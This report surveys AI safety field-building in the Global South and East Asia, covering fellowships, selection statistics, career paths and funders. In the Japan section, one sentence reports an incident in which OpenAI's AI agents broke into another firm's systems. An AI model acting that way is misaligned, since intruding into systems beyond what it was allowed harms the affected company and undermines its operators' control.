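By 2026 such events had become much larger. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes one of the 17 physical sites of a competition that Apart Research organised for the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Colombian teams took the top three places in Latin America, and two of those teams had worked in Bogotá. Of the 16 Bogotá participants who answered a survey, 14 said they were now trying to move into AI safety work, though Gelves told readers to treat this result with caution.

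Gelves was the main organiser, and he relied on AI agents to build the website, research and draft the outreach, and handle much of the administration. Using agents this way makes it easier to start a group without staff, but it doesn't give the 14 people a next step. Gelves said he would consider doing the work full time if someone funded it.

Language is another obstacle. The field's main courses and most of its research are in English, so students may need good English just to find out whether the subject interests them. Carreras con Impacto ("careers with impact") offers career support in Spanish, and in March 2026 the Forum index listed a Spanish guide written by beginners for beginners. A Spanish translation can serve about 20 countries, so the same effort can reach far more people than a translation into Hungarian or Nepali. Translations mostly help beginners, though, because anyone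 who goes on to an international fellowship will still have to work in English.

### South Africa and Kenya

In November 2024 the Condor team took its camp to South Africa, where it worked with the local group AI Safety Cape Town. The week cost $61,004, or about $2,540 for each of the 24 participants. Most of the money went on the venue, food and travel. Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal* budgets $5,527 for a five-week fellowship, presumably because it needs no hotel or international flights.

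Eight of the South African participants (a third) later applied for entry-level positions. All eight passed the first screening, and two reached the later stages. Participants also founded AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, which the team describes as the first there.

In the camp's surveys, the number of participants who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to 8 over the week, but the number who saw funding as a barrier rose from 5 to 10. As they came to understand the field better, more of them noticed that few people were paying for this work.

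One of the Condor team's organisers left around this time, and the South African partners took on more of the operations. South Africa now has a group that can run its own programmes, AI Safety South Africa, led by Leo Hyams. In April 2026 it finished a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together without conflict. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the programme accepted 10 fellows, about one in every 100 applicants, which implies roughly 1,000 applications.

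The fellowship was held in Africa, but at most four of its ten fellows came from the continent. The ten came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African. The named mentors worked at institutions such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the fellowship, and an American company supplied computing power. When the organisers appealed for more donors in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, they had money for only six fellows and worried that the group would be too small to form a useful network.

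Cape Town gained the ability to run such a programme and a closer link to its university. Jonathan Shock, who directs the University of Cape Town's AI initiative, also helps lead a new research hub on African AI safety, peace and security. The university's *About the Hub* lists a planned honours-level course in AI safety, workshops on testing AI systems and a curriculum for African policymakers. A university course can outlast the grant that started it because it doesn't depend on one organiser's salary. The hub also aims to train at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries and to influence policy in two, according to the university's *Impact & Outcomes*.

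Kenya's ILINA Program recruits within Africa. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, lectures at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to his profile at CSER, a Cambridge research centre (*Cecil Abungu*). ILINA has held seminars and fellowships since about 2022. ILINA Program (2024) describes a seminar that students could attend in Nairobi or online from anywhere in Africa, and a research fellowship open to recent graduates. At the time, the program covered animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. Alumni had gone on to GovAI's fellowship and other programmes, though ILINA did not say how many.

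ILINA paid each fellow $3,500 in 2024 for about three months of project work, at least 20 hours a week. It later tried to raise the stipend to $12,000, closer to what similar fellowships elsewhere pay. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* shows the fundraising appeal $79,950 short of its goal, or more than six stipends at the proposed rate. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, receives funding on ILINA's behalf as its fiscal sponsor. ILINA was still recruiting in early 2026, when *Junior Research Fellowship* listed a deadline of 27 February.

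A low stipend favours applicants whose families can support them, and it makes an ordinary job in law or software more attractive to everyone else. Paying at an international rate avoids this, but the same budget supports fewer people. The higher rate is probably worth it for a fellowship meant to give a graduate several months of serious research, though a reading group can manage without a stipend.

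### Singapore, Japan and the Philippines

Wealthier Asian countries have universities, officials and technology companies that could pay for AI safety work, so organisers there disagree more about what to do first. In 2026 a research engineer in Tokyo responded to a proposal that treated Japan's AI safety field as short of money. He agreed that it was, but argued that the main problem was the lack of a strategy. He thought more money would change nothing until the country had chosen which problems to work on.

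He argues that none of the Asian "middle powers" (countries other than China) can match American or Chinese spending on advanced AI or the salaries that go with it. Each therefore needs, he says, a specialty that suits its government and economy and is ambitious enough to keep good researchers at home. He recommends putting technical work that helps governments check and control AI systems ahead of research into exactly how the models work.

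Singapore is his model. Its government has concentrated on testing and certifying AI systems that businesses already use, and a minister explained that companies ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" The Singapore AI Safety Hub, which an outsider founded with local help, has moved in the same direction, growing from a local group into one that recruits specialists in AI agents, verification and model evaluation from abroad. The hub built a prototype for inference verification, meant to let outsiders check how someone is running a model, and showed it at a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Neo Research, a project that began at the hub, published an independent audit of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

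In the same month, FAR.AI opened its first international office, in Singapore. The engineer counts this as a win for Singapore's strategy but concedes that the strategy may not have caused it. Singapore is also rich, English-speaking and on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, and a better plan would not give Japan those advantages.

Japan does have people working on AI safety. The engineer was teaching a technical AI safety course to more than 20 students in Tokyo and doing research with Shiba AI, a safety lab there. He also noticed that a major newspaper ran a good front-page explanation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems. He complains that Japan's AI safety institute is missing from the panels where its Korean and Singaporean counterparts explain their work, so foreign researchers can't know what jobs there might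 be in Tokyo. He knows the subject at first hand, but his employer has contracts with that institute and the Cabinet Office and could benefit if the government took his advice.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Somebody has to be paid to talk to officials and researchers before a country can choose a specialty, and a grant for one or two organisers would cost little. A large fund for Japanese research makes more sense after that. Following the government's interests also carries a risk that the engineer doesn't mention. Businesses want testers to check whether a product works reliably, and a field built around that demand could end up with few people studying loss of control.

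Organisers in the Philippines have got further with their government than the Brazilian organiser might have expected in 2023. According to the Tokyo engineer, a working group in the House of Representatives invited Safe AI Philippines to speak on a proposed AI law in July 2026. Safe AI Philippines suggested a new institute for technical audits and protection for whistleblowers at companies that use AI, though these proposals may not become law. A graduate of a local course in AI governance who works as a House researcher had also helped put the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into a bill. His case fits the advice to train people first, because the course gave Safe AI Philippines' cause a supporter inside the legislature, which a new group could not have got by requesting meetings.

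### China

In China, organisers cannot rely on foreign grants or local donors. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, argued in October 2026 that a shortage of money holds back the country's AI safety field more than a lack of concern does. Its writer had met talented people in Beijing who would have loved to do this work full time but had no clear way to make a living from it outside an underfunded doctorate or a handful of jobs.

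China has the wealth to fund AI safety work. Its billionaires own about $2.2 trillion, roughly a quarter of what American billionaires own. Yet Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, and individuals gave 22%, or about $4.6 billion. In the United States, individuals gave 67% of the total, about 80 times as much as Chinese individuals gave. This difference matters because a few very rich individuals paid for much of the early AI safety work in the West.

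China's 2016 Charity Law explains part of the gap. It gave charities a clearer legal status and tax incentives, but made them register, disclose their finances and accept supervision. Article 4 requires them to work "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China." Donors mostly choose causes the state already approves of, with 37% of donations going to health and 25% to education. Corruption scandals have also made people reluctant to give. A wealthy donor who wanted to start an independent AI safety institute would be backing an unfamiliar cause in a sector where the government discourages organisations from setting their own agenda.

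A second law, also from 2016, limits foreign money. Foreign non-profits must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British think tank ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits had received 80 to 90% of their funding from abroad, but came to receive the same share from Chinese sources in the years after the law. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese government would probably not let foreign funders support Chinese organisations on a large scale, even if it became much more worried about AI.

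This leaves most of the work to state-backed institutions that also have other priorities. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese research on the risks of advanced AI, but it also builds its own models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also builds models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country internationally, draws on its member institutions' existing staff. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that Canada and France have organised their AI safety institutes similarly. Beijing-AISI works under a bureau of the Beijing city government.

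Such institutions can influence national standards more directly than any independent group. They are less useful to a graduate with an unusual idea. In San Francisco or London, that graduate might find a small non-profit willing to fund several years of work that neither the government nor any AI company considers important. The Chinese system depends more on credentials and seniority, and gives fewer people the chance to pursue a question before officials take an interest in it.

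Companies in China do pay for safety work that helps them get regulatory approval. Anyone who offers certain generative AI services to the public there must file with the internet regulator, and more than 6,000 filings had gone through by March 2026. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes applications with a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. Vendors on the shopping site Taobao offer help with these applications. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translating it as "safety" can mislead. Much of this business is making sure that a chatbot gives acceptable answers about Taiwan or the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. Customers pay mainly for approval, though a firm with the right staff could also test for more dangerous behaviour.

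Concordia AI shows that an organisation outside the government can work openly on extreme AI risks in China. Brian Tse, a former investment banker, founded it as a social enterprise in Beijing, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). It publishes safety scores in Chinese and English for 47 AI models, covering manipulation, loss of control, and help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a report by an American podcaster, notes that it does so without apparent difficulty. Concordia's success doesn't show that a second such organisation could find funding.

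Some Chinese people give a more cultural explanation. One commenter in an online discussion of effective altruism in China wrote that altruism itself puts people off, and that they want to earn money and work in an exciting field. He recommended plain arguments about human survival and about keeping effort and work meaningful. This is one person's impression, but it partly supports the argument about money, since people would need less idealism to take an AI safety job that paid well and carried some prestige.

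Brain drain is a weaker explanation for the small size of China's AI safety field than it would be in Kenya or Colombia. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that a growing number stay to work. Many of these researchers are in China, but the jobs they are offered are in building AI. A foreign funder's most realistic options are probably joint research with Chinese universities and support for Chinese students abroad, and even these need legal advice.

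### What such groups are for

The people who run and fund these programmes have different goals. Some want to find talented people and send them to established organisations. Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship, which YouthHubAfrica advertises to young Africans, selects people from around the world for placements of three to six months with leading AI safety organisations. This approach makes most sense if a few companies and governments will decide how AI develops, because one more good researcher at a company in San Francisco could then matter more than a new institute in Lima.

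Emigration weakens this approach. A group that sends away its best members loses the people who would have taught the next class, and some of those who leave may end up in work that makes AI more dangerous, as the Brazilian organiser saw. A visa can make it harder to leave such work, because someone whose right to stay depends on one employer cannot easily move from an AI company to a small safety non-profit. But emigrants can also help people at home by telling them which fellowships are worth applying for, mentoring newcomers and recommending them for jobs.

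Others would rather build institutions where people already live. Hyams said the Cape Town fellowship "has proved that we run world-class programmes from Cape Town", and he expects people to look back on it as a turning point for the city's AI safety field. The Tokyo engineer argues for national specialties with the same aim. This approach is slower and costs more, and it fails if the new institution has no jobs to offer. It is more convincing in countries that can influence how businesses use AI or what governments agree internationally, because foreign researchers cannot easily do that work.

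Many local organisations start with different risks. In Nigeria, more than 50 people from across Africa joined a fellowship on AI ethics and governance. The Guardian Nigeria's *Over 50 pan-African fellows inducted to strengthen AI ethics and governance* lists the fellowship's concerns as biased algorithms, exploitation of personal data, weak accountability and exclusion. Osasuyi Dirisu, who directs the Policy Innovation Centre, urged the fellows to create knowledge together instead of passively receiving it.

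Strathmore University, where Abungu teaches, has a policy centre, CIPIT, with similar priorities. AI4D's *Developing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Africa* says the centre supports rights-based and inclusive AI policy and studies who holds power over the technology. Six East African fellows completed its first AI policy fellowship in July 2025, according to CIPIT's *AI Policy Fellowship Wrap Up Ceremony* (2025). At Strathmore, a Kenyan law graduate who wants to work on AI can therefore encounter two quite different ideas of what matters.

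People who worry about losing control of advanced AI can reasonably object to adopting the local list entirely. Other organisations already work on bias and data rights, and a group founded to address extreme risks would abandon its purpose if it stopped talking about them. But if it talks about nothing else, an audience with more immediate problems may react as the Brazilian organiser described.

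The ILINA Program seems to have looked for topics that satisfy both. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* suggested studying how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks from AI. Its next list, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, begins with advice to African policymakers, including what evidence from African countries could support it. The list also includes research on threats that are specific to the Global South and would not arise without the most advanced AI systems. The aim is still AI safety, but more of the questions now need someone who knows the region, which gives a researcher in Nairobi an advantage she would not have in a general study of how AI models work.

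Choosing local topics does not necessarily give local people control, because foreign organisations pay for much of the work on both sides. The Pulitzer Center, an American journalism organisation, reports that it chose 13 AI accountability projects in Africa, Latin America and Asia from 160 applications. The Washington office of Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation created a fellowship to help civil society experts attend the United Nations' AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. AI Safety South Africa and ILINA also depend on foreign money. A funder who wants a group to follow local priorities can let the group's organisers write the research agenda, and can promise not to withdraw the grant if they change it.

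## Training people and helping them into jobs

Someone in Lisbon or Nairobi who becomes interested in AI safety usually starts with an introductory course, either online or at a local group. A common route from there is a short bootcamp, part-time research with a mentor, a full-time fellowship and then a first job, though many people skip or repeat stages. ML4Good runs bootcamps in several parts of the world. SPAR, a Kairos programme, pairs newcomers with researchers online, and AI Safety Camp puts them into teams, each with a set project. MATS offers a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London, and ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a similar one in Cambridge, England. All five programmes take people from outside the hubs.

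| Programme | Length | Place | Money | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good | 8 days, full time | Residential camps in several regions | Free teaching, room and meals; participants usually pay for travel | About 20 places per camp, roughly one applicant in seven |
| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Remote | No stipend | 13% to 33% in autumn 2025, depending on the number of projects applied to |
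| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | Remote | $1,000–1,500, only when donors cover it | No recent figure |
| MATS | 10 weeks, full time | Berkeley or London | $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel | 5.7% in summer 2026 |
| ERA | 10 weeks, full time | Cambridge | £10,000 plus travel and visa costs; fellows pay their own rent | 30–35 places |

### Courses, bootcamps and first research projects

Many people don't get past the first stage. Carreras con Impacto, which teaches Latin American students about AI and other global risks, received 1,449 applications for its online courses and accepted 351. About two thirds of those accepted finished, so roughly one applicant in six completed a course. Dropping out is not necessarily a failure, because an introductory course also helps people find out that the work doesn't suit them.

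ML4Good runs eight-day camps for people who have already taken a course or done something similar. Its technical track is for people with some technical background, while its governance and strategy track also covers operations, media and field-building. A typical round attracts 130 to 150 applications. Each camp serves the region it is held in, and the camps advertised for spring 2026 included locations in South Africa and Canada as well as Europe. Applicants outside the hubs therefore don't have to compete with applicants worldwide, and the people they meet live close enough to work with later. The camps are short enough for an employee to attend during annual leave, but eight days doesn't allow for serious research, so participants go home with contacts and a plan but no proof that they can do the job.

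A SPAR project can supply some of that proof. Participants work part time on a mentor's project, so they can keep a job or continue a degree. SPAR does not require research experience. In autumn 2025 it had 309 participants in 55 countries, according to Kairos.

Choosing the right project makes a large difference. In that round the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application has the same independent chance p, the chance of getting at least one place from n applications is

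1 − (1 − p)^n.

If we take the middle of each range, p is about 9% for people who sent one or two applications and 5% for people who sent six to ten. Each extra application was less likely to succeed, perhaps because people had already applied to the projects that suited them best, but together the extra applications still seem to have helped. People who apply widely may also be more determined, which would partly explain why they did better overall.

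SPAR's mentors often want a particular skill, such as economics or experience with one programming tool, and may turn down an excellent applicant who lacks it. SPAR advises technical applicants to work through ARENA, a programming curriculum for AI safety, and to repeat the experiments in published papers. Policy applicants need good writing samples, which can be class papers or blog posts.

AI Safety Camp offers some projects that need no programming. One of its 2026 teams, for example, planned a YouTube channel of short videos. Remmelt Ellen, who was asking for donations at the time, presents the camp in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* as a way into the field for people outside the Bay Area and London. Its small stipends let young researchers concentrate on a project without taking side jobs. When money is short, the camp pays team leaders first and then team members in low-income countries.

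Remote programmes can grow quickly because they need no offices or housing. A commenter on *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* noted that SPAR had accepted about three times as many people as MATS. The commenter would bet that the average SPAR participant's research has significantly less impact, but conceded that the two groups differ in other ways and suggested studying them over time.

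### Getting into a full-time fellowship

MATS has published an unusually detailed account of how it chose its summer 2026 fellows. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. Further scoring by language models reduced the field to 804, who then applied to particular mentors. The mentors considered 519 of them further, usually through a test or an interview, and listed 189 they would take, 63 of whom went on a waiting list. Nearly two thirds of all applicants left the process before a mentor had looked at them.

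Competition has grown quickly. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows 878 completed applications three cohorts before summer 2026, which drew well over twice as many. MATS now runs three fellowships a year instead of two, so rejected applicants can reapply sooner.

Most offers went to people who had chosen the empirical track, which involves experiments on AI models. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for their second-stage score:

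0.50 R + 0.35 T + 0.15 S,

where R is research skill, T is technical skill and S is soft skills. Machine-learning engineering makes up half of T, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplies R by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, by 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it is distant. Suppose a marine biologist and a machine-learning researcher have identical scores before this adjustment. The biologist's total ends up 20% lower, which is a real handicap for scientists who change fields in mid-career.

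Mentors also looked for different skills depending on their research area. Interpretability mentors favoured applicants who were strong in mathematics and research. Those in control, which studies how to use an AI model safely even if it can't be trusted, gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills.

Adding more courses to an application seems to help little. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had done predicted mentors' choices barely better than chance (0.525, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). An applicant's understanding of the risks was a better predictor. MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and compared their answers with a reference list. Mentors chose 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with the list, and 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. The question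 may partly reward people who know what MATS thinks.

Across several cohorts, MATS (2026) found that publications were the most consistent sign of a promising applicant. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped more than any other kind. This favours people in the hubs, who are more likely to know someone who can write one. For everyone else, a remote project with a SPAR or AI Safety Camp mentor is one of the few ways to get such a reference without moving.

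Even a careful selection process makes many mistakes. In three MATS cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who was admitted, but not how highly mentors later rated them. Everything in the applications together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. These relationships are weak partly because only admitted applicants have ratings, and they are more alike than applicants in general. Still, rejected applicants have little reason to see the decision as a reliable measure of their ability.

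Applying again is worthwhile. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors chose 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, though some of this gap exists because people who came close are more likely to reapply. In an older comment, Kidd wrote that many people MATS rejected were skilled researchers or engineers who couldn't find a better option, and that working alone was worse for them.

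ERA says it looks for people who explain their reasoning clearly and admit what they don't know. It accepts undergraduates and industry professionals without formal research experience. It interviews applicants twice and contacts their references.

### Mentors and places

The programmes SPAR and MATS have found more people willing to supervise than Reuben (2026) suggests. In *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, Reuben writes that there are "only a handful of mentors and organisations" working to reduce the risks of the most advanced AI. SPAR's spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, about 50% more than the round before, and SPAR says it did not lower its standard for mentors. In winter 2024–25, MATS had about 80 places for fellows, but 87 people applied to mentor and together asked for 223 fellows.

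The main shortage is of very experienced mentors with time for close supervision. SPAR typically wants mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a former MATS fellow, and its mentors can commit as little as two hours a week. That is enough for a first project, but probably not for someone who needs daily guidance. Money and office space also limit numbers. MATS, for example, had 63 people on its waiting list because the cohort was full, although mentors had put all of them on their own lists.

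Research managers can take some of the pressure off mentors by keeping fellows' projects on schedule and helping with ordinary problems, so that mentors can concentrate on the science. 80,000 Hours says the field has many early-career people but few experienced managers, and that experienced staff sometimes manage others out of necessity.

This gives mid-career professionals a way into the field. One research manager at MATS spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, then changed careers in 2025 after courses with BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. Another had been a user-experience researcher at Google for 12 years. He did independent AI safety research, taught for BlueDot and mentored for SPAR along the way. Both could use what they had learned in earlier jobs instead of starting again as junior researchers.

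### The jobs at the end

The most obvious next job after a fellowship is at a research organisation. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, lists METR and Apollo, which test how dangerous AI models are, among the places that need people. Employers want staff who already understand the field and can work without much direction. A fellowship helps with both, but many people need longer. Former fellows from winter 2023–24 told MATS that their biggest remaining obstacles were having few publications and a lack of funding.

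Many fellows therefore take paid extensions before looking for a job. MATS reports that more than 80% of its fellows receive one, for 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month. That is about $92,000 over a full year, a useful benchmark for a junior researcher's pay, though a stipend may not come with an employee's pension or job protection. 80,000 Hours says the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job, and that AI companies can pay some employees millions of dollars, which safety organisations can't match.

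A university can be the best research employer for someone who wants to stay in their home country, since most countries have universities but few have an AI safety organisation. MATS suggests a master's degree or doctorate with a strong supervisor as one way to prepare for its fellowship. Publications and degrees also keep their value if the person later leaves AI safety. The disadvantage is that a doctorate begun in 2027 will probably end after 2030.

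Government institutes and policy groups need people who know how a particular country works. This favours local applicants, and many government jobs are closed to foreigners. Few countries have a government employer that recruits as much as the UK AI Security Institute. Policy fellowships are competitive. One round of a fellowship at IAPS, a policy research group in Washington, drew thousands of applications. At MATS, 3.8% of applicants who selected the policy and strategy track received an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who selected the empirical track, though applicants could select both.

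Paid campaign work is a smaller field, and many campaigns depend on volunteers. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) ran an article whose title called being a nuisance to AI companies, from outside or inside, a real job now. In it, Rodriguez mentions the Midas Project and Nightingale, which tell the public what the companies are doing. Someone with experience in journalism or political organising could move into such a role without a research fellowship. But in a country with no funded campaign, they may first have to raise the money for their own salary.

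### Field-building as a career

Field-building employers seem to struggle to find qualified applicants, while research fellowships get more applicants than they can take. Kairos and Constellation expect only about 300 people to train in non-research fellowships in 2026, compared with some 2,000 research fellows. While IAPS was sorting through thousands of fellowship applications, it was also hiring someone to help run the fellowship and heard from only a few qualified people. According to 80,000 Hours, leaders across the field agree that many people in research and policy jobs should be field-builders instead. Some of these leaders are trying to hire, so they have an interest in saying this, but IAPS would probably have heard from more qualified people if good applicants were plentiful.

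80,000 Hours recommends this work to people who are adaptable and good with others. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group before joining its staff, says people who think they would be good at almost anything should try this work. Useful backgrounds include managing people, running complicated projects and starting organisations. Technical knowledge helps too, especially for writing courses or managing researchers.

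Its review also warns that field-building provides relatively weak career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that help someone get their next job) outside AI safety. An employer who has never heard of AI safety can understand a published paper or a job with a senator, but may not know how to judge an AI policy fellowship the applicant helped organise. Field-builders often work on many subjects without becoming expert in any, and they have less work to show and fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. For these reasons, moving from research or policy into field-building is easier than moving back.

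Field-builders have better career prospects inside AI safety. They meet many people, can see fairly quickly whether a course or event worked, and may gain senior responsibilities early if their project grows. Many senior staff at AI safety organisations started in field-building. 80,000 Hours also expects AI progress to make social and entrepreneurial skills more valuable, because they are hard to automate.

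The warning is more serious for someone who starts a national group than for someone who joins an organisation in London. If a London employer closes, its staff can look for another AI safety job in the same city. The founder of a group in Romania may have to apply to a bank or a ministry and explain what she did for the past three years. She can protect herself by keeping evidence that outsiders understand, such as a budget she managed, a team she led or a course that a university adopted. Someone unsure whether to choose research or field-building should probably try research or policy first, because moving from those into field-building is easier than the reverse.

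Training for field-builders is improving but still scarce. The Generator Residency helps people start a project within three months, and MATS added a founding and field-building track in autumn 2026. People can also try field-building with less commitment by volunteering to lead discussions in an online course, which they can do from anywhere.

### Moving to a hub or staying

Some of the newest jobs still require a move. In September 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten advertised the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a new organisation founded by the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The institute wanted to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians in the Bay Area by January and to reach 30 to 100 by September 2027. A mathematician in Warsaw or São Paulo would have had about four months to apply, get a visa and move. When hiring this quickly, it is easiest to take people who already live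 nearby or have the right to work in the United States.

The fellowships also prefer people to come in person, but they make it easier. About half of MATS fellows are international, and people of any nationality can apply. MATS helps foreigners get a J-1, a temporary American exchange visa, though a fellow who wants an ordinary job in the United States afterwards will generally need another visa. If someone can't get into the United States, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says they can probably work from London instead. ERA sponsors British visas but leaves fellows to find and pay for their own housing.

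Family ties are harder to accommodate than visas. A parent may be able to leave home for eight days but not for ten weeks. MATS considers requests to participate remotely case by case, including for family obligations, but the decision depends mostly on the mentor. ERA will discuss such requests but says it will most likely refuse. As a compromise, some programmes start with a week together, followed by two months of part-time work from home.

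A temporary move is often the best choice. MATS fellows can do the 6-to-12-month extension remotely, so someone could spend ten weeks in Berkeley, build relationships that are hard to form online, and then continue from home on a stipend. People who already work remotely can visit a hub once or twice a year. Avital Morris, who lives in New York, wrote a post for 80,000 Hours in October 2026 with tips for meeting AI safety people in the Bay Area without moving there.

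A permanent move makes more sense for someone who wants to do technical research at a leading company or needs close supervision than for a policy specialist, whose contacts and knowledge may be useful only at home. Before resigning from a job or giving up a flat, an applicant should have a signed offer and a visa. Moving first and looking for work afterwards used to be a common plan for junior researchers, but it is now a considerable risk because thousands of fellows are looking for jobs.

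### Advice to beginners in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Rodriguez urged listeners who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. Until then, she had tended to say "maybe" when people asked whether they should switch careers. She changed her advice because she thinks that AI companies may soon hand most of their research to AI systems, and that people outside the companies could lose their influence within 12 to 18 months. She acknowledges there may be more time.

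Her argument draws on Claire Zabel, who leads work on short-timeline projects at Coefficient Giving, a major funder of 80,000 Hours. If T is the number of months left in which a person can make a difference and s is the number of months it takes to switch careers, waiting one more month loses a share of

1 / (T − s)

of the useful time. With a year left and three months needed to switch, the loss is one ninth, or about 11%. Reuben's announcement for ERA calls the next two to three years critical. With three years left, the same delay costs only 3%. The case for rushing therefore depends almost entirely on how much time remains, which nobody knows.

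The usual sequence of programmes is poorly suited to a one-year deadline. Someone who finished an introductory course in December 2025 could have joined SPAR in February, applied to MATS by 7 June and finished the fellowship on 4 December 2026. Even with no rejections, that would have taken a year, and only the last ten weeks would have paid a stipend. Someone who expects to have only one year should skip as many stages as possible and apply directly for jobs that use their existing skills. This is realistic for an experienced lawyer, manager or security engineer, but much less so for a second-year undergraduate.

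Zabel thinks most people should try to influence AI companies, work on policy that can change quickly, or do research that will be useful soon. This makes a long doctorate less attractive than it was, and makes operations and advocacy more attractive to people who could start immediately. Rodriguez's main advice on how to enter the field has changed less. She still tells people to take a course, write, and build something that employers can see. Her colleague Luca built a website that matched people with AI safety jobs, and someone who had seen it recommended him to 80,000 Hours.

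Views differ on how much research work will be left for beginners. Rodriguez cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recently suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. Astral Codex Ten described the Mathematical AI Safety Institute's work as impossible to automate. SPAR's technical projects typically still require strong coding skills, and MATS mentors want evidence that an applicant can do good research, so a beginner probably can't get in by relying on an AI model alone. It makes sense for beginners to learn how to choose questions and check results as well as how to write code, since the first two skills should still be useful if AI systems do more of the routine work.

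Language models have made written applications harder to judge, so ML4Good added an interview. It also rejects AI-written applications. MATS uses language models to score applicants, but applicants whose text appears AI-written seem to do worse in its selection. Its analysis recommends a clearer policy on this. 80,000 Hours now encourages people to start with an AI adviser, and Astral Codex Ten notes that the organisation's human advisers are very busy. A local organiser who has an hour to read someone's application, or knows which employers can sponsor a visa, may therefore be more useful than before.

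Rodriguez's colleagues who advise people on career changes say that people reasonably often give up once they see how much work a change takes. Some are right to, especially if they have dependants and little in savings. But people can make a first attempt without leaving their jobs. The initial MATS application takes one or two hours, and people can do a SPAR project in the evenings. Someone outside the hubs can apply to several programmes and jobs, and resign only when one of them makes an offer.

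## Raising money

A volunteer group can run its first course for almost nothing, but it needs much more money once an organiser wants to do the work full time. Most AI safety groups have little to sell, so they depend on grants. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest source, and gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than 70% of the total from the funders below.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Mean grant in 2025 |
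|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | $1.8M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | $390,000 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | – |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | $370,000 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | – | – |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | $26,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | – | – |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | – |
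| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | – |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | – |

The totals come from a public tally from summer 2026 and are partly its author's estimates. For Longview, the author doubled the amount it had moved in the first half of 2026. Some money is counted twice because a few of these funders also give to each other.

Coefficient's mean grant was about 70 times Manifund's, so a two-person group will usually start with one of the smaller funders. Several of the larger ones rarely suit a national group. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Schmidt Sciences supports academic research, which could help a group that includes a professor. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, focuses on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its AI programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity,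 the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

### How the main funders decide

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient accepts applications and publishes calls for proposals, but it usually finds grantees through its own research. Organisers its staff have never met are at a disadvantage, which is one more reason to visit a hub occasionally.

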